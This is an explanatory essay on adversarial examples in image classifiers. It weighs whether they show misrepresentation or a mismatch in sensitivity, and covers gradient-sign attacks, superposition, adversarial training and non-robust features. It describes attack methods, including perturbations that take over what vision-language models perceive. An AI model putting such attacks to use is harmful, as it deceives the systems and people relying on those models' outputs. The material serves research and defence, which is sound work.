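# Adversarial examples: do classifiers misrepresent their inputs, or are they sensitive to different things than people are?

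## What adversarial examples are and what the dispute is about

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has altered so that the system changes its answer, although people see no relevant difference from the original. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), Google's image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and his colleagues added a faint pattern of static, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same. The static alone did not produce that label; the network's top answer for it was "nematode", at 8.2%.

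Both sides agree that "gibbon" is the wrong label in such a case, but they disagree about why the network gives it. One view is that the network misrepresents the second picture, much as a person might mistake a coil of rope for a snake. The other is that the network responds to a real difference between the pictures that people do not see, so people and the network are sensitive to different things and neither misrepresents anything.

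### Images, scores and labels

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 32 by 32 pixel picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of ten kinds of object, has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, written x, and returns a score p(c|x) for every label c in a fixed set. The scores add up to 1, which is why people call them confidences, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

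Engineers produce this function by training the network. They start from arbitrary parameter settings, run the network on images that people have already labelled, and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that the correct labels score higher. ImageNet, the dataset behind the panda case, supplies 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out that the "correct" label in such datasets is what people perceive it to be, and that nobody checks it against an independent ground truth.

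A perturbation is the small change δ added to an image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers most often measure its size by the largest change to any single colour value in the image. For CIFAR-10, they usually cap this at 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value moves by more than eight steps.

In the panda example the cap was 0.007, which Goodfellow and his co-authors equate with the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made on 32-bit numbers inside the computer and was too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication. If so, the two published panda pictures are identical.

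In most adversarial examples, people can see the change. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, separates pairs of inputs that people cannot tell apart from the far larger number that they can. In one of his examples, a network relabels a Labrador "Weimaraner" after a visible perturbation. People notice the change but treat it as irrelevant to the dog's breed. The definition therefore allows a visible difference, as long as it is not *relevant*.

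There is no agreed definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers to apply it to any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no requirement that the change be small. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), also uses the word "mistake" but adds that the input must resemble a valid one to a human. These definitions work well enough for security, but they are awkward when the question is whether the classifier makes a mistake and, if so, what kind. For that question, it is safer to define an adversarial example neutrally, as an ordinary input plus a perturbation chosen so that the classifier changes its label although people see no relevant difference.

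### Fooling images

A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a classifier confidently labels it as a familiar object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated such images with an evolutionary algorithm. In one version, the program started with random pixels, mutated them, and kept a variant whenever it scored higher for some label than any earlier image had. Within 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images for every digit that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. The method was less successful against a network trained on ImageNet, where 20,000 generations of mutating raw pixels produced images above 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

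The perturbed panda has a correct label, which the network gave to the original image, but no label on the list is correct for a fooling image. A person would answer "nothing in particular", and the network has no such output. This forced choice explains only part of the absurdity, since the networks could have spread their scores thinly over all the labels and did not. Nguyen and his co-authors also tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining. This did not help much for the digit networks, because new images could fool each retrained network.

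### The discovery in 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect through a search. Given an image x and any target label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier output l for x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

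The failures were surprising because these networks correctly labelled new images, including views of an object that differ greatly pixel by pixel. Researchers had assumed that the networks would at least assign the same label to two nearly identical images. Szegedy and his co-authors note that tiny perturbations do not normally change what an image shows, and many methods in the field rely on that.

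The direction of the change caused the errors, rather than its size. On one small digit network, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network still labeled about half of them correctly. A random change almost never points in the same direction as these perturbations.

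Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Perturbations computed for one digit-recognition network caused a 20.3% error rate in a slightly smaller one, and examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. This suggests that the examples were not an accident of one training run.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work. They report "robust accuracy", the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the cap. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. The resulting estimate can be too high but not too low. One standard CIFAR-10 network in their comparison classifies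 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Misclassification, misrepresentation and mismatch

Calling the panda case an error runs several things together.

A *misclassification* is an output label that differs from the correct label for the task. Comparing the output with an answer key is enough to identify one, whatever happens inside the network.

*Misrepresentation* requires a state with *content*, meaning a state that conveys something about the world and so can be true or false. The state misrepresents if its content is false of the input or the world. For example, a fuel gauge with its needle at the halfway mark has the content that the tank is half full. If the float has jammed and the tank is empty, the gauge misrepresents the tank. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content, but the gauge is an easy case because its designers decided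 what the needle's positions mean.

A system's *sensitivity* describes which differences between inputs change its response, and by how much. Two systems have a *sensitivity mismatch* when one responds to differences that the other does not. The philosopher Buckner (2020) gives the example of tetrachromats, the many animals and few people with four kinds of colour-detecting cell in the retina instead of three. They can see a stark contrast between colours that look alike to everyone else, but neither group is wrong about the colours.

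Any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose a programmer swaps the words "panda" and "gibbon" in the table that turns a network's final scores into text. The network now misclassifies every panda, but its internal states have not changed, so they still accurately represent whatever they did before. The reverse happens to people who know the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. They correctly say that the lines are equal, but their visual experience still misrepresents the lines as unequal.

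The same illusion is an example of misrepresentation without mismatch, since two people looking at the lines respond alike and both see them wrongly. A mismatch can also involve an error on one side. For example, a smoke alarm set off by steam too thin for anyone to see is more sensitive than the people in the house, but it is still wrong to signal a fire.

Neither the network's wrong label nor its response to a real difference in the input shows whether it misrepresented that input.

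### What the two readings claim

On the misrepresentation reading, the perturbed panda photograph puts GoogLeNet into a state that represents, roughly, that a gibbon is there, which is false. If this is right, the photograph should produce the internal state that ordinarily accompanies gibbons, with its usual effects on later processing. On a strong version of this reading, the patterns in the perturbation are also noise with no dependable connection to gibbons, so a network that learned from them would learn nothing about real gibbons. On a weaker version, the patterns may have that connection, but the representation is still false, just as a forged banknote is fake despite having features that normally go with real money.

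The sensitivity reading appeared almost as early. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (slides from November 2014, with later additions), Shalizi reasoned that if people cannot tell the paired images apart and networks can, the two must sort images by very different features. He added that fooling images show the same thing, since a change that is enormous to a person can leave the network's label unchanged. He also pointed out that even ten million training images are isolated points in a vastly larger space, and that training does not require smooth behaviour between them, so on this view the network does what its designers set it up to do.

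If the sensitivity reading is right, the patterns the network picks up should recur across networks and help with labelling ordinary photographs. The internal state that produces the label "gibbon" should track some property that the altered picture really has.

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that for any classifier, and for all but one of its classes, a comparatively small perturbation can change the label of nearly every image in the class. They conclude that this sensitivity is a basic property of classifiers, rather than the design flaw others had taken it to be. The theorem removes one argument for the misrepresentation reading, that a properly working system would have no such weak points. It is less useful for defending the mislabeling of the panda image, because it concerns all possible images, most of which are static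 that nobody would photograph, and because a change that is small by its measure may still be visible.

The evidence from 2013 is relevant to the choice but doesn't settle it. Buckner observes that transfer between networks is hard to explain if the networks had merely overfitted noise, which is evidence against the strong version of the misrepresentation reading. The weaker version is still possible because networks can share errors, just as people share the Müller-Lyer illusion. Buckner proposes that some of the patterns are artefacts, which are systematic products of how the processing interacts with the data. For example, the drop in pitch of a passing train's horn misleads a naive listener about the horn, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed well.

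The animal in the photograph was a panda, which fixes the correct label but doesn't settle whether the network's internal state was about animals at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy have a better argument, which doesn't depend on what people can see. They argue that a change smaller than the precision of the recording device carries no information, so it is not rational for a classifier to respond to it. This argument works for the panda but doesn't extend to perturbations of eight steps in 255, which an ordinary image file can record.

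### What depends on the answer

People often cite adversarial examples as evidence that networks do not really represent the things they name. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew a similar conclusion, comparing the networks to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on natural images but has no grasp of the underlying concepts. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network misrepresents a panda as a gibbon. Only a state with content can be false, so anyone who says the network misrepresents the picture accepts that it represents something. The failures would count against representation altogether only if they showed that the network's internal states have no stable content, which is different from showing that those states are wrong.

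A more modest conclusion is that networks are poor models of human vision. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) treats this as one of the main reasons adversarial misclassification matters, then asks whether some of the gap comes from how researchers compare people with machines. Salvatore and his co-authors say that networks are far less robust than people, but qualify this by adding "or at least" that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Researchers find those perturbations by searching for inputs that fool networks, and people who are not fooled by them have not been tested with a similar search for inputs that fool humans.

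The dispute is also about whether classifiers should be judged against human perception. Goodfellow thinks they should. Adversarial examples do not confuse people, so he concludes that correct classification is possible and should be the goal. This is hard to dispute when a system's task is to give the label a person would give, since a mismatch with people that changes the label is then an error by definition. But other tasks have answers that do not depend on what anyone sees. Buckner's example is protein folding, where the network AlphaFold, on its first entry in the field's main competition, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such success may rest on patterns that people cannot follow. If so, discarding every pattern that is invisible to people would lose real predictive power, but trusting them all would mean relying on some artefacts.

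## How an imperceptible change moves a classifier's output

A classifier turns pixels into a label by repeatedly computing weighted sums. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. It then passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer repeats this procedure on the results, using its own weights. The last layer produces one raw score per label, and a final step rescales these scores into confidences.

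A classifier's weights stay fixed after training, so GoogLeNet used the same weights to produce both "panda" and "gibbon", and only the input pixel values differed.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple classifier, a single weighted sum. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and outputs "panda" if the sum is positive and "gibbon" if negative. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

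The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the sum by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, most of the changes cancel out. The net change is then typically the square root of the number of inputs times the size of one shift, or 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The first perturbation therefore typically moves the sum 100 times as far as the random one, although both change each input by the same amount.

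Whether 1.0 is a big shift depends on how large the sum usually is. If the inputs vary by about 0.5 in either direction and are unrelated to the weights, the same square-root rule gives a typical sum of about 0.5. A shift of 1.0 is then enough to reverse most labels.

In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the cap on each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Adding pixels increases the shift without making any single change more visible. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that random noise fails because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one direction that moves the output.

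A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but a smooth function behaves almost like one over a small enough range. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It is a list with one number per input, giving how fast the network's error measure rises as that input rises. The general version of the attack is:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how badly the output of a network with parameters θ fits the correct label y for the image x, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by the maximum the cap allows, in whichever direction increases J.

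Goodfellow and his co-authors first tried this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, where the formula gives the worst possible perturbation exactly. When each pixel could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper digit network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily.

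### Linearity and steepness

Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When the researchers gradually increased ε, the size of the change, the network's raw scores changed along nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a network whose units respond only near particular learned points. It made many errors on altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

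*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity is the cause, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

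That conclusion is right about the strict version of the explanation, which treats the network as linear between the two images. But the worked case needs only a steep slope, and a slope with many bends can still be steep. The claim that the output changes very quickly in a few directions therefore still stands.

A steep response to small input changes does not by itself favour the view that classifiers misrepresent their inputs. In the worked case, the 1.0 drop in the sum accurately reflects how the inputs changed. If the task had been to report whether the sum was positive, the new label would be correct. The label is wrong only if the weights depend on things irrelevant to the task, and the linear argument does not explain why they would.

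### Transfer and the case against overfitting

The adversarial examples found in 2013 also fooled networks trained on separate data. This suggests that the examples don't come from overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training images instead of patterns that hold more widely. If they did, two networks trained on different images should make different mistakes.

The networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and his co-authors altered digits to make a deep network misclassify them, then tested a shallow linear classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same one of the nine possible wrong labels 84.6% of the time. The proposed explanation is that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with one network's weights then partly lines up with another's, which is often enough to cause an error.

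A classifier that averaged the outputs of twelve networks, each started from different random settings, still mislabelled 91.1% of images altered to fool it. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging should have cancelled them out.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an overview of this research, compares overfitted networks to hastily written programs, which are unlikely to share a bug. One reader reasonably objected that people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks rules out accidents of a single training run or a single sample of images, but not mistakes that the task or the training method causes in every network.

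Transfer is also compatible with geometric explanations. Bastounis and his co-authors describe a theorem under which one perturbation can fool two different classifiers if both are accurate and the data has a particular mathematical form.

### Boundaries in high-dimensional space

Some researchers think small changes can alter labels because almost every image, having so many dimensions, lies close to a boundary between classes. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each correctly labelled by its hemisphere. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. One of those coordinates is the point's height above or below the equator, so with 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of points lie within 0.1 of the equator. For most points, a small step across the equator will therefore change even a perfect classifier's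 label.

But a point that crosses the equator changes hemisphere, so its new label is correct. The altered panda image still shows a panda, even though the classifier labels it a gibbon. The equator example shows how a small step can change a label, but not why the new label would be wrong.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on each sphere. The right answer depends only on a point's distance from the centre, not on human perception. A classifier can therefore be wrong by the task's own standard on inputs that ordinary testing almost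 never reaches.

It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs, which occupy a small and highly structured part of the space of possible images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric explanations.

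Salvatore and colleagues studied trained networks instead of idealised data. For each label, they considered the set of images that a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction will be close to any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

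However, the team sampled each set by starting from random static and adjusting it until the network was confident. A fragile network needs only a small adjustment, so the samples remain mostly static and keep its thousands of dimensions. The measurement is therefore partly another way of describing static's closeness to every label, rather than an independent cause of it.

The researchers also examined CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". A high score for the bedroom text therefore can't be good evidence of a bedroom across all possible images, although it may be quite good evidence among photographs.

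### Superposition

Superposition concerns how a network stores information, while the earlier explanations concern the shape of the classifier's response. Many researchers think that a network stores each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which causes some interference between them.

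For example, a network might represent five features as five arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. It reads each feature by measuring how far the activity points along that feature's arrow. If feature A is absent but one of its neighbours is fully active, the reading for A is about 0.31. The network can learn to ignore readings below, say, 0.4, but if both neighbours are fully active, the reading rises to 0.62 and the network treats A as present. Ordinary images rarely activate both neighbours at once, but an attacker can search for a change that activates both.

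Interference supports the misrepresentation reading more than the other explanations here do. The internal signal that normally accompanies feature A occurs without A, and later layers use it as usual. The signal is false if its content is that A is present, but true if its content is "A, or both of A's neighbours", so we need a theory of content to decide whether interference causes misrepresentation.

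The early evidence comes from toy models, very small networks for which researchers choose the features themselves. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability in the original 2022 toy model more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended that work with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Vulnerability closely tracked superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. It dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

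Gorton and Lewis then tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Their strongest attack raised the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts. Gradient-sign perturbations raised it only to 128, even though they also fool ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis had to estimate the features with a second network, and they could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 itself. They think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they established a direct causal effect on vulnerability only in the toy models.

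In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task whose correct labels don't depend on human judgement. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct label after every perturbation and count only the cases where it hadn't changed.

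When the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those that the overlaps predicted. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. An attacker could still change the network's label, but only by changing the evidence enough to make the new label correct. Both networks were linear, but only the one with overlapping features made adversarial errors, so the overlap explains a difference that the linear argument does not.

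The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on data with no correlations between classes arranged their features differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. If photographs constrain networks in a similar way, separately trained classifiers would have the same interference and weak points.

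The evidence is weaker for real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and squeezed its ten classes into two dimensions before the final step. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The network with ten dimensions labelled 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 58.7% for the network with two. Interference therefore explained the attacks best in a network too inaccurate for most practical uses. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

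Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found more direct counter-evidence. If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network more robust should reduce superposition. They trained networks to resist attacks and estimated how many features each layer stored. The number fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes but rose by up to 100% on those with two. Networks with more capacity also tended to gain features. The counts depend on a second network that extracts the features, but the findings are still hard to reconcile with the idea that more superposition always means more vulnerability. The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number, which would also fit the dip that Gorton and Lewis found.

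### What adversarial training achieves and costs

Adversarial training is the main defence. Engineers generate perturbed images during training, give them the labels of the originals, and train the network on both sets of images. They keep generating new ones because the perturbed images that the network misclassifies change as its weights change.

In the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and his co-authors, adversarial training reduced a digit network's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, as expected from the coin-toss calculation.

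Madry and colleagues later trained networks against stronger attacks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes one of their digit classifiers, whose accuracy held up until the perturbations were large enough to look like deliberate edits. For example, the attack removed part of a 9's loop to make it a 4 or a 7, and a person might then change the label too. The classifier remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack, and some of the perturbations still contained meaningless specks.

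In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training works by discarding non-robust features, patterns that help predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. He built a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried, including two at which an ordinary network kept all 100. The design makes this result less surprising, because the strong features were 30 times larger, so a weak feature contributed roughly 900 times less to the squared error that the network was trained to reduce.

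Gorton and Lewis list heavy computation and lower accuracy on ordinary images among the drawbacks of adversarial training. The loss of accuracy is common but not universal. In the 2014 experiments, the digit network's error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version reached 0.78%. Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and his co-authors put the typical confidence of robust networks at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they label correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

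Larger networks may avoid some of the trade-off between accuracy and stability. Bastounis and his co-authors describe a theorem in which every accurate network of a certain size is vulnerable on a particular set of data, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable. But *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a robust network may exist even if no practical training method can find it.

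Adversarial training also assumes an answer to part of the dispute. It gives every image within the cap on the size of the change the same label as the original, so any change in the network's label counts as a mistake. The method's success shows that engineers can change what a network is sensitive to, but not that the network was misrepresenting its inputs before.

### Image classifiers and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

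Image classifiers without adversarial training are still easy to fool. In Salvatore et al.'s 2026 comparison, the standard network had 0% robust accuracy, and even the most robust networks they tested assigned each label to a far wider range of images than people do. Bastounis et al. write that experiments suggest all convolutional networks, a very common type of image classifier, are vulnerable on almost any image. In their demonstration, changes too small to notice switched the label from "peacock" to "scorpion", "Rottweiler" or "toaster".

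Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, have the same weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports attacks that replace what a model perceives with something the attacker chooses, with perturbations capped at 4/255, half the usual cap for CIFAR-10. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) targets only the part of the model that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. These perturbations do not depend on the rest of the system, but the paper leaves open whether they transfer between models.

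Attack success rates vary with the model and with how much the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes two studies from 2023. In one, perturbations of 1/255 could fully control the captions produced by OpenFlamingo, a model whose weights are public. In the other, researchers without access to the weights of Google's Bard changed its image descriptions in 22% of attempts. The 22% figure is three years old, so it is a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed against the commercial models of 2026.

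## What the classifier picks up in the changed image

Many small changes to an image can add up to a large shift in a network's output, but only if the network's weights respond to them. This arithmetic doesn't explain why training would produce such weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training produces them because they help the network classify ordinary photographs. On their account, these photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, networks learn to use the patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. If this is right, a network that labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" has picked up a pattern that does predict gibbons in ordinary photographs.

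### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number. How furry a picture looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anyone. They consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature so that its average over all images is 0 and the average of its square is 1. A feature is useful to degree ρ if

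E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over images x and their correct labels y. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature points to the correct label on average. A feature is *robustly* useful to degree γ if it still does so after the most damaging perturbation δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ > 0.

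A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

For example, suppose a classifier must tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements, and an attacker can change each one by up to 0.25. Measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but individual animals vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. Measurement B averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation within each species is just 0.02. After rescaling, A has a usefulness of 0.71 and B of 0.98. Under attack, A falls to 0.53 and B to −1.47, so B now indicates the wrong animal. B is therefore non-robust, but without an attack its sign is almost never wrong, while A's is wrong for about one animal in six.

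Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. The best classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation), which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 250. For a typical cat, the weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26. Lowering B by 0.25 reduces the sum to −36.5, so the classifier outputs "dog".

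The attacker's change is small compared with the distances between animals on A, but it is more than twelve times B's standard deviation. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, the attacker's and the one the data supports. In their analysis, adversarial training works as if it added spread to every measurement, which reduces the weight on B far more than on A.

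### Training on wrongly labelled pictures

To find out whether real photographs contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples. They used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to perturb each training image until that network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then assigned the image that label. The total size of each perturbation was at most 0.5, which is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

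In one version they picked the new labels at random. In the other they moved every class along by one, so that every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". They trained a network from scratch on each collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The network got 63.3% right after training on random labels and 43.7% after training on shifted labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect", the figures were 87.9% for random labels, 64.4% for shifted labels and 96.6% for normal training.

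The collection with shifted labels gives the better evidence. Every picture in it that looked like a bird was labelled "cat", so a network that learned only from visible shapes would call every real bird a cat and score close to zero. To recognise real cats, the trained network had to learn from something those pictures shared with real cats, and the perturbation was the only thing Ilyas and colleagues had added.

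*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tests another possible explanation for the result with random labels. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add a faint trace of ordinary, visible cat features. When the labels are random, nothing else in the picture competes with that trace, so a network can learn from it. Goh attributes at least 23.5% of the 88% accuracy to this leakage. Leakage can't explain the result with shifted labels, because there the trace of a cat competes with a clearly visible bird that carries the same label.

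### Training on filtered pictures

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. They could not delete the features one at a time, so they used an adversarially trained network to construct new images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations to the original in the network's last internal layer. They gave the new image the original's label. The new image should keep the original's features that the network relies on, while everything else comes from the unrelated image and so has no connection with the label.

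They then trained a new network on the filtered images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | Perturbed, up to 0.25 | Perturbed, up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
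| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Filtered through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Filtered through a standard network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, changing only the training images raised accuracy on mildly perturbed images from 4.49% to 48.20%. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training data contains.

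Training on the filtered images also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about ten percentage points. Most of that loss probably comes from the filtering process rather than the missing non-robust features, because the control kept those features and still lost almost eight points.

The control images mostly look like the unrelated pictures that Ilyas and colleagues started from, so people would say their labels are wrong. A network trained on these images still classified 87.68% of real photographs correctly.

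### Why this supports the sensitivity reading

The networks trained on shifted labels learned about real cats from the perturbations. They would have learned nothing about them if the strong version of the misrepresentation reading were right, so that version is false of these perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon. Training optimizes a network only to predict the label, and for that purpose a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other pattern that predicts equally well. People call features like tails and ears meaningful and the other patterns noise because they can't see the other patterns.

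The same idea explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the shifted-label images. The kinds that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Does the second network only copy the first?

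Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that the new network in these experiments learns from the old one. He briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, unaltered and with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% test accuracy.

Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with those labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits, although its training data included none. Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its outputs.

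In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the new network learns something from the old one and argue that it must be learning useful features. It can't be copying the old network's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. Learning useless features would not have helped the new network classify real photographs. As an example, they suggest that a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background. A new network could learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

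This is a good reply, and a difference in how the experiments chose labels makes it stronger. Wallace's labels came from the first network, but Ilyas and colleagues chose theirs at random or by a fixed rule. Their second network could therefore learn from the first only through the perturbations, and the dispute is about what those contain.

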